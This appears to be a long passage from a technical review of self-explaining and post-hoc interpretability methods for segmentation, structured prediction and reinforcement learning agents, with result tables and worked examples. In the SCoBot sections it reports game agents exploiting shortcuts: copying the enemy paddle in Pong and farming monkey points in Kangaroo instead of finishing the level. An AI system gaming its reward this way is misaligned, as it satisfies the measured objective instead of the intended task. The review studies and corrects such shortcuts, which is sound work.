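The real data consisted of texts and images. Bibtex is a collection of texts described by 1,836 possible words, and the black box assigns any of 159 subject tags to each text. SOInter found the 30 most important words in each text for a given tag, and Seyyedsalehi and colleagues combined these into one list per tag. The list for "games" begins with "games", "learning", "game" and "design". The list for "graph" begins with "observations", "serum" and "acids", and "graphs" appears only in eleventh place. "Fish" and "splendens", which together suggest a species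 of fighting fish, appear under both "ontology" and "HCI" (human–computer interaction).

A strange word on such a list could be a mistake, or it could be a real indirect influence if it is evidence for another tag that often occurs with this one. Readers can't tell which from the list, and this is a serious limitation for a method designed around links between outputs.

A further experiment compares the F1 scores of predictions made from SOInter's selected features and from randomly selected ones. With 150 features, SOInter's selection scored 0.261 and the random one 0.057. With 20 features, the scores were 0.075 and 0.022. *SOInter* doesn't name the dataset, though the number of features suggests Bibtex. Random selection is easy to beat, and the experiment includes no other explanation method.

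For images, the black box separated horses from the background in pictures of 24 by 24 pixels. When the target was one pixel near the middle, SOInter mostly selected pixels around it, as expected. Fully explaining one picture would require 576 interpreters, one for each pixel.

### ProtoSeg: labelling pixels by resemblance

A segmentation network can instead be designed to explain its own output. *ProtoSeg* (Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2023) modifies DeepLabv2, a standard segmentation network, to label each location by its similarity to learned prototypes. For example, the prototypes of a bus may be patches of training images that show windows and wheels.

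DeepLabv2 first turns the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors. ProtoSeg compares each vector with ten prototypes per class, converts the similarities to class scores as ProtGNN does, and enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the image. Training adjusts the network and the prototypes together. It then replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image, just as ProtGNN replaces its prototypes with real examples.

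Without further constraints, several prototypes of a class may respond to the same part of an object. ProtoSeg discourages this with a *diversity loss*. For each prototype, it measures the distance to every location that truly belongs to the class and converts the distances to a distribution over these locations. For two such distributions U and V, it computes

D(U, V) = ½KL(U‖V) + ½KL(V‖U)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The diversity loss is the average of exp(−D) over all pairs of prototypes in a class. Two identical distributions have D = 0 and contribute 1, the maximum. If one puts 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three locations and the other 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, D is about 1.46 and the pair contributes only 0.23.

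Adding this loss, with a weight of 0.25, reduced the overlap between the prototypes' most active regions from 48% to 27% on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and from 58% to 24% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. It also made the segmentation 2.5 and 5.6 points more accurate, respectively. On pictures of cats, one prototype responded to the nose and another to the neck. A third followed the animal's outline, which is harder to interpret as a part.

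The next table compares ProtoSeg with the ordinary network by mean intersection over union. Intersection over union is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together, and the mean is taken over the classes. COCO and ImageNet are the image collections used to pretrain the networks.

| Model | Pascal VOC, validation | Pascal VOC, test | Cityscapes, validation | Cityscapes, test |
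|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2, COCO | 77.7% | 79.7% | 71.4% | 70.4% |
| ProtoSeg, ImageNet | 72.1% | 72.9% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| ProtoSeg, COCO | 68.0% | 68.7% | 55.4% | 56.8% |

In Sacha and colleagues' results table, the better version of ProtoSeg scores 3 to 7 points below the ordinary network, and the gap is 10 to 16 points when both models are pretrained on COCO. Their introduction nevertheless reports no significant decrease in performance. The gap was smaller on microscope images, where ProtoSeg scored 76.6% and the ordinary network, U-Net, scored 78.7%, though the test set had only ten images.

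ProtoSeg explains little about how pixels depend on each other, because its prototype layer classifies each location separately. The original DeepLabv2 can add a CRF that links the labels of different pixels, but Sacha and colleagues left it out, so no step makes one label depend on another. Context still affects each label, because the layers before the prototypes process the whole image. A location may resemble the "bus wheel" prototype partly because there is road beneath it, but the explanation would show only the wheel. This is the same kind of leakage as in PhiNet's phonemes.

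### Newer segmentation models

Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation*, include more context in the explanation. Their model, ScaleProtoSeg, learns prototypes at four scales, so one may show a wheel and another most of the bus. It then combines them in small groups whose activation is a weighted geometric mean:

group activation = a₁^w₁ × a₂^w₂ × …

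The weights add up to 1. With two equal weights, activations of 4 and 1 give a group activation of 2, while 4 and 0.01 give only 0.2. A group responds strongly only when all its prototypes do, so it can represent "a wheel, on something that looks like a bus". But it combines views of the input at one location and doesn't use the labels predicted for neighbouring locations.

*PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026) abandons the built-in design because that design lowers accuracy. On the Pascal VOC validation set, it lists 71.8% for ScaleProtoSeg and 72.0% for ProtoSeg, against 77.7% for DeepLabv2. PiPS explains a finished network by *rotating* the features in its last layer, replacing them with new combinations of the same features. It applies the same rotation to the final weights, so the two cancel out and the predictions stay the same. PiPS learns a rotation that makes each new feature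 respond to a small, compact region. It then shows the user where a feature is most active in the image, beside training patches that activate it strongly.

PiPS scores 85.7%, the same as its base network, DeepLabV3, because post-hoc methods leave accuracy unchanged. Its lead of almost 14 points over ProtoSeg is therefore weak evidence about the methods, since ProtoSeg is built on the older DeepLabv2. To keep the background out of the explanation, Adamczyk and colleagues limit PiPS's search for evidence to the region that the network assigned to the class, so PiPS can never show that the network recognised a boat by the water around it. *EU-Nets* (2025), a paper on medical images, similarly criticises Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, because in segmentation it mainly highlights the predicted region without explaining the decision.

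### A jointly trained model with linked outputs

*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) describes models, called CENs, that learn to predict and explain at the same time and include links between outputs. A neural network reads the context, such as a patient's measurements over time, and produces the weights of a simple model. The simple model then makes the prediction from a list of named attributes, and its weights are the explanation. For structured outputs, the simple model can be a CRF.

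Al-Shedivat and colleagues used this design to predict how long patients in intensive care would survive. They divided time into intervals and gave each interval an output y that is 1 if the patient has died by then. The probability of a sequence of outputs is proportional to

exp(sum over intervals t of [yₜ × (attributes · weightsₜ) + ω(yₜ, yₜ₊₁)])

The term ω links neighbouring intervals and prevents a change from 1 back to 0. With three weeks, only the sequences 000, 001, 011 and 111 are possible. Suppose the weighted attributes add up to −1, 0.5 and 1 in the three weeks and ω adds nothing to the scores of the permitted sequences. The probability of death by the second week is 62%. If the third week's sum rises to 2, that probability rises to 67%. The second week's weights have not changed, so a doctor who read only those weights would miss part of the reason for the prediction.

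The table compares a CEN with a plain CRF and with a CRF on top of a neural network. The weights of the second CRF apply to hidden features, so they have no readable meaning. SUPPORT2 has 9,105 patients and 156 weekly intervals, and PhysioNet has 4,000 patients and 60 intervals. Accuracy is for predicting whether a patient is still alive at the times by which 25%, 50% and 75% of patients had died or left the study. The last column gives the relative error in the predicted time of death.

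| Data and model | Accuracy at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT2, CRF | 84.4% | 89.3% | 79.2% | 0.59 |
| SUPPORT2, neural CRF | 87.7% | 89.6% | 80.1% | 0.62 |
| SUPPORT2, CEN | 85.5% | 90.8% | 81.9% | 0.56 |
| PhysioNet, CRF | 93.2% | 85.1% | 65.6% | 0.14 |
| PhysioNet, neural CRF | 93.9% | 86.3% | 68.1% | 0.11 |
| PhysioNet, CEN | 94.8% | 87.5% | 70.1% | 0.09 |

The CEN beat the neural CRF on seven of the eight measures, so the readable model sacrificed almost no performance here. Its explanations were also useful, since a chart of the weights over time exposed an attribute that recorded whether the patient had died in hospital, which the researchers then removed. They could have removed more, because the remaining influential attributes include the patient's condition two months into the study, which nobody knows at the start.

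The CEN explains little about the links between outputs. The CRF always has the same chain structure, and ω is the same for every patient and mainly excludes impossible sequences. The explanation a doctor sees is a set of attribute weights for each week. The network that produces these weights is still a black box. Al-Shedivat and colleagues warn that if the context predicts the answer by itself, this network may produce one set of weights for each answer and make the attributes irrelevant, much like the private codes in graph networks. They propose penalizing weights that reveal the answer. This risk applies to SUPPORT2, where the context and the attributes were the same 50 variables.

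Structured prediction has received less attention than other areas. The survey by Ji and colleagues reviews applications of self-interpretable networks to images, text, graphs and reinforcement learning, but doesn't cover structured prediction as a separate area.

### Inputs, other outputs or pairs

An explanation of one output can consist of input features, other outputs, or pairs that show what influenced what. Take the verb tag for "flowers" in "The plant flowers". The first kind of explanation would list the words "The" and "flowers". The second would cite the noun tag for "plant". The third would show that "The" makes "plant" a noun, and that a noun before "flowers" makes "flowers" a verb.

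SOInter, ProtoSeg and PiPS explain an output using parts of the input. Inputs are the safest choice for checking whether a model relied on legitimate evidence, because every influence on the output starts there. But they can mislead when a word matters only because of another tag, as the Bibtex lists show.

Explanations that cite other outputs are more useful to someone who wants to correct the model, since fixing one tag may fix several. But the tagger chooses its tags together, so tagging "flowers" as a verb supports tagging "plant" as a noun, and vice versa. An explanation that cites only outputs can therefore be circular, because two wrong tags may support each other without showing the user which word caused the mistake.

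Linking pairs of outputs avoids circular explanations if the chain of links ends in an input. *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (2017) explains translations and similar outputs with components that each link parts of the output to parts of the input. It argues that an explanation should grow with the size of the input and output. The method would also need links between outputs, and their number grows quickly. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs of tags, and even SOInter's tiny horse pictures have 165,600 pairs of pixels. For images, whole regions would be more practical units than pixels.

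An energy function can be used to find the pairs that matter by changing an input feature twice, once with the other outputs free to change and once with them fixed, and comparing the effects on the target. In the simulated example, raising x₄ changes y₁ when y₂ is free but not when y₂ is fixed at 0, so the whole effect occurs through y₂. SOInter already trains an energy network that could be used for this comparison, although the results would be only as reliable as the network's imitation of the black box.

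## Reinforcement learning agents that explain by predicted consequences

In *reinforcement learning*, each output affects the next input. An *agent* observes the current *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*. It then receives a number called a *reward*, and the state changes. The agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns actions to states, and the agent is trained to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. In the game Lunar Lander, for example, the state describes the position and motion of a small spacecraft, and the agent can fire one of three engines or none. It gains reward for landing on the target and loses reward for crashing.

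Many agents choose by estimating a *Q-value* for each action. This is the total reward to expect after taking the action and following the policy from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Q(state, action) = expected value of (r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and β is a discount factor slightly below 1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. After each step, it moves its estimate of that action's Q-value towards the reward it just received plus β times the highest Q-value in the new state. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) is a neural network that learns Q-values this way.

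These choices are harder to explain than a classifier's labels. Nobody has marked the right action for each state, so a doubtful choice can't be checked against a correct answer. An action may be good only because of something that happens fifty steps later, which a heat map of the current screen can't show. The agent's behaviour also produces its training data, so its estimates may be poor in situations its policy avoids. The Q-values explain little. If the main engine has a Q-value of 52 and the left engine 31, a user learns which one the agent will fire but not why.

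*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) introduces *embedded self-prediction* (ESP), a design in which an agent computes its Q-values from named predictions about the future.

### Choosing through named predictions

A person first lists features that a program can measure at every step, such as whether the main engine is firing or how much the spacecraft's tilt has changed. For each feature, the agent learns a *general value function*, or GVF, which is like a Q-value with the feature in place of the reward. Suppose a feature is 1 whenever the main engine fires and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor for features, γ, is 0.9. If the engine fires now, one step later and three steps later, the discounted total is

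1 + 0.9 + 0.9³ ≈ 2.63

The GVF predicts the average of this total over the possible futures. A *combining function* C, which is a neural network, then turns all the predictions for an action into its Q-value:

Q(state, action) = C(GVF₁, GVF₂, …, GVFₙ)

The combining function receives only these predictions, so the agent must base its choice on them, much as a concept bottleneck bases its prediction on its concept scores. The agent learns each GVF from what happens later in the game, which gives these units a firmer basis than most of the video concepts had.

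The features must break the future down into meaningful parts. If the only feature were the reward, its GVF would be the Q-value, and the combining function could copy it. The agent could play well, but its explanation would only repeat the Q-value.

### Training the predictions and the choice together

The GVFs predict what will happen under the agent's own policy, but that policy depends on the GVFs. Lin and colleagues train both at once with an algorithm called ESP-DQN. It stores every step of play and repeatedly draws random batches of stored steps. For each one, it finds the action a′ with the highest Q-value in the next state and computes two targets:

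target for the GVFs = feature values + γ × GVFs(next state, a′)

target for the Q-value = reward + β × Q(next state, a′)

In the engine example, the feature is 1 now and the total from the next state onwards is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81, so the GVF's target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.81 ≈ 2.63. The values on the right-hand side come from copies of the networks that change more slowly, because otherwise the targets would shift with every update.

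In ESP, the Q-value's error updates only the combining function, not the network that outputs the GVFs. Joint training therefore can't distort the GVFs as directly as it distorted the concept scores in the patch-based bird classifier. The reward can change a GVF only by changing the policy, which changes the future that the GVF has to predict. The combining function might still exploit systematic errors in the predictions, but training doesn't push the GVF network to produce them.

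Lin and colleagues prove convergence for a simplified version that stores its values in tables. Under the usual conditions for Q-learning, such as repeatedly trying every action in every state, the policy converges to the best possible one, and the GVFs come arbitrarily close to that policy's true totals. The proof assumes that the algorithm waits long enough between updates of the slower copies. It also assumes that the features are rich enough for the combining table to distinguish the predictions of any two choices with different correct Q-values. It is not known whether the result holds when the copies change after every update. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but ordinary DQN has no general guarantee of this kind either.

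### Dividing the difference between two actions

ESP explains why the agent preferred one action to another. If the combining function were a weighted sum, each GVF's contribution would be its weight times the difference between its predictions for the two actions. A neural network has no such fixed weights, so ESP uses *integrated gradients*, which replaces each weight with the combining function's average slope along a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's.

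Suppose the combining function multiplies two predictions, u and v. For the rejected action, both are 1, so the Q-value is 1. For the chosen action, u is 3 and v is 2, so the Q-value is 6. Along the straight line between these two points, the slope with respect to u equals v, which averages 1.5, and the slope with respect to v equals u, which averages 2.

contribution of u = 1.5 × (3 − 1) = 3

contribution of v = 2 × (2 − 1) = 2

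The contributions add up to 5, the difference between the Q-values. Lin and colleagues call an explanation with this property *sound*. (Their software approximates the averages with 30 steps along the line.)

Soundness is a weaker guarantee than the word suggests, because other divisions also add up to 5. Changing u first and v second would credit u with 2 and v with 3, while the opposite order would credit u with 4 and v with 1. Integrated gradients are a reasonable compromise, but a correct total doesn't prove that they are the right choice. The points along the line also mix two futures, and there may be no action that leads to such a mixture. A complex combining function therefore needs its own explanation, which depends on a convention for dividing credit. A weighted sum would be easier to understand, but people can't always find features from which a weighted sum produces good play.

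With many features, even a correct list of contributions is too long to read, so ESP picks out a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones together. It finds this set by adding up the positive contributions, largest first, until their sum exceeds the combined size of the negative ones. If the contributions are +5, +1 and −3, the set contains only the +5, but if they are +2, +2 and −3, it contains both positive ones. The set leaves out the negative contributions, which a user may want to see before relying on the choice, so Lin and colleagues mark the set on a chart of all the contributions.

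### Performance in three games

Besides Lunar Lander, Lin and colleagues used Cart Pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and Tug of War, a strategy game they built on StarCraft II. Tug of War has two lanes, and each player has a base in each lane. Before each 30-second wave, the players choose a lane and buy buildings that produce one of three kinds of unit. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If no base has been destroyed after 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses. In a single state, a player can have thousands of possible purchases to choose from.

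| Game | What the GVFs predict |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | distance, velocity, tilt, each leg's landing, engine use, safe landing |
| Cart Pole | changes in the position and speed of the cart and pole, and how the game ends |
| Tug of War, 17 features | damage to each base by each kind of unit, which base ends up weakest, whether the game reaches wave 40 |
| Tug of War, 131 features | also money, units produced, surviving units and damage between kinds of unit |

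The comparison included two ordinary agents, a plain DQN and an agent with ESP's two-part network but no named features, which had to learn what to represent in its narrow middle layer. Over ten training runs each, all the agents performed statistically indistinguishably on Lunar Lander and Cart Pole. On Tug of War, ESP did as well as the ordinary agents or better, and the version with 17 features won nearly 100% of its games. The two-part network without named features never learned to play when its middle layer had only 17 numbers.

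The explanations did not reduce performance in these games. ESP's advantage in Tug of War is harder to interpret, because its features gave it information at every step about which units had damaged which base, while the ordinary agents learned only from the final win or loss. This extra information may have helped more than the requirement to explain. ESP also achieved its near-perfect record against only one opponent, the one it had trained against.

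Lin and colleagues checked the GVFs' predictions against the true totals, which they measured by playing out many games from test states. The average error was small by the end of training in all three games. In Cart Pole the error started low, because an agent that drops the pole immediately has a very predictable future, then rose sharply before falling.

### Explanations that exposed mistakes

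Some explanations confirmed that the agent had sensible reasons. In one Lunar Lander state, the spacecraft was falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the agent fired the main engine. It preferred this to firing the left engine, which would have worsened the rotation. The velocity and landing predictions were the main reasons for that preference, and the landing prediction alone was enough to explain it. The velocity prediction alone was enough to explain why the agent preferred the main engine to doing nothing.

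The more useful examples came from bad decisions. Lin and colleagues took a Cart Pole state with the cart near the right edge, where the agent correctly pushed left because of the cart's position. They then mirrored the state by reversing the sign of every value, which put the cart near the left edge. The agent still pushed left, towards failure, and the minimal sufficient explanation contained only the pole's angle. The wrong action alone would have revealed the mistake, but the explanation also showed which predicted consequence the agent had weighted too heavily. The researchers suspect that the agent had rarely been near the left edge during training.

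In one Tug of War game, the agent sent units to defend its top lane. Its GVFs predicted that under an alternative action that neglected the lane, one kind of enemy unit would do 80% damage to the top base, compared with almost none under the action it took. In another game, against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent had 1,500 minerals to spend as a large attack approached its bottom base. It bought a single building and lost. Its GVFs predicted that a larger purchase would protect the base, but a prediction of damage to the enemy in the top lane outweighed that benefit. The agent had never lost to such an attack in training, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it needed more varied opponents.

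### Outcomes that nobody named

Lin and colleagues interpret the last mistake as a plan to save minerals for a later attack in the top lane. The 17-feature agent has no GVF for minerals, so they had to infer the saving from a prediction about damage. An explanation can't include an outcome that has no GVF. If that outcome affects the reward, the agent may play worse, or the combining function may rely on a predicted feature that usually accompanies it, and the explanation will then credit that feature instead.

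A longer list of outcomes makes explanations longer. The agent with 131 features makes predictions about money, but Lin and colleagues needed eleven groups of charts to show one comparison. They argue that many applications already have meaningful features, or that experts can supply them with reasonable effort. Other agents explain using relations between objects or stored example situations instead of a list of outcomes.

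Some of the naming can also be automated. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite an agent's reward code so that it returns a separate value for each meaningful part. The Q-value then splits into the same parts. This is close to a special case of ESP in which the features are the parts of the reward and the combining function adds them up, so dividing the credit does not require integrated gradients. However, the method can name only parts that the reward already contains, so it cannot break down the Q-value of a Tug of War agent that is rewarded only for winning.

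### When an outcome is expected

A GVF also hides timing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a prediction of 0.81 for a crash could mean a certain crash in two steps or an 81% chance of one now. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, separate these cases by predicting the outcome at each future step. Their method learns the discounted total up to every step h and takes differences:

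expected outcome at step h = (total through step h − total through step h − 1) / γʰ

They tested it on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and deliver them without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed that pickup was most likely at steps 4–5 and drop-off at steps 9–10. They also showed some chance of refuelling, since the taxi turns back for fuel if it meets traffic early on. With 9 units, the predictions showed the taxi refuelling first and collecting the passenger only from about step 18. Comparing the two cases reveals a threshold in the policy between 9 and 10 units of fuel, which a single total would have obscured.

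Unlike ESP, this method is post-hoc. Ruggeri and colleagues trained the taxi's policy before the forecasts, so the taxi doesn't use the forecasts to choose actions. An ESP agent could in principle use a separate prediction for each step, but its combining function would then have many more inputs to explain.

### Wrong predictions

An ESP explanation can be faithful to the agent's choice even when its predictions about the world are false. In one Tug of War example, the 131-feature agent predicted a negative number of surviving units. The contributions still added up to the difference in Q-values, because soundness doesn't require true predictions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) similarly distinguishes explaining the outcomes of an agent's behaviour from explaining estimates of those outcomes, which is what ESP does. ESP explanations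 therefore suit an engineer looking for the cause of a bad decision, which may well be a false prediction, but they are dangerous for a user who treats them as forecasts.

This problem especially affects comparisons between actions, because they need a prediction for the action the agent rejected. The taxi task was simple enough for Ruggeri and colleagues to calculate the true probabilities and compare them with their forecasts. The typical error was below 3 percentage points for every kind of event. The largest errors were between 12 and 28 points for actions the policy chose, and between about 20 and 78 points for other actions. Their description of the explanations as reliable and trustworthy is fair on average, but the worst forecasts were for rejected actions, which the comparisons depend on. Adding a margin of uncertainty to each forecast, as they suggest, would help.

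Predicted consequences can come from a simulator instead of a learned model. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) introduces SPOT, a post-hoc method that builds a tree of possible futures. At each point, SPOT samples 100 actions from the policy and simulates where each distinct action leads. Gozlan and Goldman applied it to a traffic light whose agent acts every five seconds, so the tree, which is three actions deep, covers about 15 seconds. SPOT compares the most likely path with the best-supported alternative and advises a human operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

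In the demonstration, a stationary car blocked a lane beyond the range of the traffic sensors. SPOT advised the operator to intervene, while a method that scored the current sensor readings showed nothing unusual. Gozlan and Goldman say that SPOT captured the later effects of the blockage, which is possible only if the simulator included the stationary car. In a real city, somebody would have to add the car to the simulator. The advice came only ten seconds after the car stopped, so without a comparison run on a clear road, it's uncertain whether the blockage contributed to the advice. And because the agent doesn't use the tree to make its choices, SPOT shows what may follow from a choice but not why the agent made it. Lin and colleagues had raised the same objection to an earlier simulation method.

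### What people can do with these explanations

Lin and colleagues left user studies for future work, which is common in this field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counted 238 papers that directly address the topic, of which only 55 tested their method on users.

One argument for ESP's comparisons is that people often explain by contrast, leaving out what both sides already know. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether such explanations are easier to use. Participants saw a decision tree describing how an agent moves through a maze and predicted its next move. Every branch of a *complete* tree ended in a move, while some branches of a *contrastive* tree ended in "same as Alice", referring to a simple rule that participants had memorised beforehand. Small trees had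 4 or 5 end points and large ones had 9 or 10.

| Size of the trees | Correct, complete | Correct, contrastive | Faster | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% | no clear difference | complete |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | complete | complete |
| Both large | 90% | 80% | complete | no clear difference |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | no clear difference | no clear difference |

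None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The complete trees did better in speed or perceived difficulty whenever they were no larger than the contrastive ones, and the contrastive trees had no significant advantage even when about half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have taken extra effort. They excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees.

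The study is only indirect evidence about ESP, because ESP compares two actions in one state and shows the predictions for both, so the user has nothing to memorise. But it does show that contrasts aren't necessarily easier to use, even though people like to give them. The chosen action's predictions alone may be more useful to an ESP user who wants to know what the agent is about to do.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) is a more encouraging study of a different question: what would have had to be different for the agent to act as the user expected. The agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A second network trains alongside it on the same experience in reverse order, learning to predict the earlier state from the later one. When a user names the action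 they expected, the two networks generate a picture of the state in which that action would have made sense.

Seventy people watched agents fail at a fictional coffee recipe in a small grid world and chose the cause of the failure from 16 possible answers. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who saw only the video and snapshots. When the cause was the removal of an object the recipe didn't need, accuracy was 27.0% with the pictures and 3.0% without them. The pictures also increased reported trust, even though the agent had failed in all four scenarios.

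The task suited the method unusually well because Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging world, then moved, blocked or removed an object. The generated pictures therefore tended to resemble the original world, and participants could find the cause by comparing two images. The reverse network's training also doesn't check that the policy would choose the expected action in the state the network generates. Placing the agent in that state would test this directly.

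## Reinforcement learning agents that explain by relations between objects

ESP explains an action by its predicted consequences, but the reason for a move in a game is often a *relation* between objects already on the screen. For example, a paddle should move up if the ball is above it. This relation is not explicit in a list of each object's separate properties. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, which choose their actions from such relations. They have this name because each decision passes through a layer of objects and then a layer of relations. The paper tests SCoBots on Atari video games, a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning.

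### From a frame of Pong to an action

In Pong, the agent and a computer-controlled enemy each move a paddle up and down and try to hit a ball past the other. A SCoBot starts with an *object extractor*, which lists the objects on the screen with their type, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous positions. Suppose it reports these heights, in pixels from the top of the screen:

| Object | Height now | Height before |
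|---|---|---|
| Agent's paddle | 120 | 120 |
| Enemy's paddle | 92 | 95 |
| Ball | 90 | 94 |

A *relation extractor* then applies fixed formulas to the list. Here it calculates that the ball is 30 pixels above the agent's paddle and rising by 4 pixels per step, and that the enemy's paddle is 28 pixels above the agent's. Other formulas give straight-line distances, speeds, colour names and the point where one object will cross another's path.

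Finally, a *decision tree* chooses the action by applying a series of tests to these numbers. One test might be whether the ball is more than 10 pixels above the agent's paddle. Here it is, so the agent moves up. The explanation is the path of tests and results that led to the action. In the game Skiing, for example, a SCoBot steered right because the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

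### Which parts the agent learns

Delfosse and colleagues used OCAtari, a tool that reads the objects' positions from the game's memory almost perfectly, so the agent doesn't learn to detect objects itself. They also wrote the relation formulas in advance. Only the last stage learns from reward, and it starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. After training, the VIPER algorithm fits the decision tree to imitate the network's choices.

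SCoBots are therefore not jointly trained in FLINT's sense. One advantage is that the reward can't change what "distance to the ball" means. But the tree is a copy made after training, so its path is the real basis for each action only if the tree plays the game. If the network plays, the tree is a post-hoc explanation that may differ from what the network did.

### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with deep agents, which learn from the screen's pixels with a convolutional network. They trained every agent on 20 million frames with proximal policy optimization (PPO). For the *guided* SCoBots, they removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards. Higher scores are better.

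| Game | Deep agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
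| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as deep agents on every game. This is roughly true of the unguided SCoBots, but the guided ones scored 21 points less than the deep agents in Boxing. The guided SCoBots' Tennis score was 0 in every run, which suggests that they avoided playing for points.

The comparison also favours SCoBots because they received nearly perfect object positions, while the deep agents had to find the objects in the pixels. The deep agents were also weak on this version of the games, which sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random. On an older version without the random repeats, the researchers' own deep agents scored 10,433 on Asterix and 13,297 on Kangaroo. The results show that a short list of objects and relations contains enough information to play these games, but not that an agent would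 play as well if it had to find the objects itself.

It is also unclear whether the scores are for the trees or for the networks that the trees imitate. The researchers say they selected the best version saved during training, which suggests the scores are for the networks.

### The wrong cue in Pong

Surprisingly, the tree for the unguided Pong agent based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

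Copying the enemy's movements usually puts the agent in the right place to return the ball, because the game moves the enemy's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, sampled every tenth frame, and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

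To check this, the researchers trained agents on the normal game and tested them on two altered versions. In NoEnemy, the enemy plays as usual but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, it stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. When the enemy was invisible, the scores of both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. LazyEnemy is the fairer test for the deep agents, because they never saw a Pong screen with only one paddle in training, and that alone might confuse them.

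Heat maps of the deep agents did not reveal this problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent playing properly. *HackAtari* (2024), which describes the altered games, warns that such maps can convince an observer that the agent understands its task. A heat map shows which pixels matter, but a question in a tree also shows how the agent compares the objects.

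Delfosse and colleagues then removed the enemy from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play both the normal game and NoEnemy. They scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, so the shortcut had not been necessary. They won by hitting steep shots that the enemy had trouble reaching.

Using concepts didn't prevent the shortcut, since the unguided SCoBots failed as badly as the deep agents. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) makes the same point: describing a game by its objects doesn't separate two objects that always move together. The concepts made the odd rule visible and simple to remove, but a person had to notice it and know that it was wrong.

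However, repairing the Pong shortcut may not require readable concepts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that blacking out everything except the objects can reduce an ordinary convolutional network's reliance on the shortcut. Working with objects also does not protect agents against shortcuts in general. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), agents that work with objects cope better when a game's appearance changes but still fail when its dynamics change.

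### Correcting the reward

Concepts also make additional rewards easier to write, because the formula can refer to "distance to the ball" instead of pixels. Delfosse and colleagues used such rewards for three problems.

In Pong, a beginner rarely earns anything. To score, the agent usually has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of its paddle, and the enemy still returns 22% of those shots. Since the paddle can be in about 156 positions, a random attempt succeeds about 3% of the time:

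6/156 × 0.78 ≈ 0.03

A random agent needed 2,230 steps on average to score a point. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball reduced this to about 820 steps. Agents trained with this reward also stopped relying on the enemy's paddle, so the reward was a second way to correct the shortcut.

In Kangaroo, the aim is to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Unguided SCoBots and deep agents collected points this way and never completed the level. Guided SCoBots, which received an extra reward, completed it every time. Delfosse and colleagues describe this reward as based on the distance to the baby, but their code gives it for moving left on some floors, right on the others, and upwards throughout, which is close to giving the agent the route.

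In Skiing, the agent loses points every second, and the large reward for passing between flags comes only at the end of the run, so it has difficulty learning which movements earned the reward. The researchers first added a reward for being close to both flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. After they also rewarded speed, it scored −6,530, compared with −17,098 for random play. On the researchers' own scale, where random play is 0 and the human score is 100, this is about 83, although they say it matches human scores.

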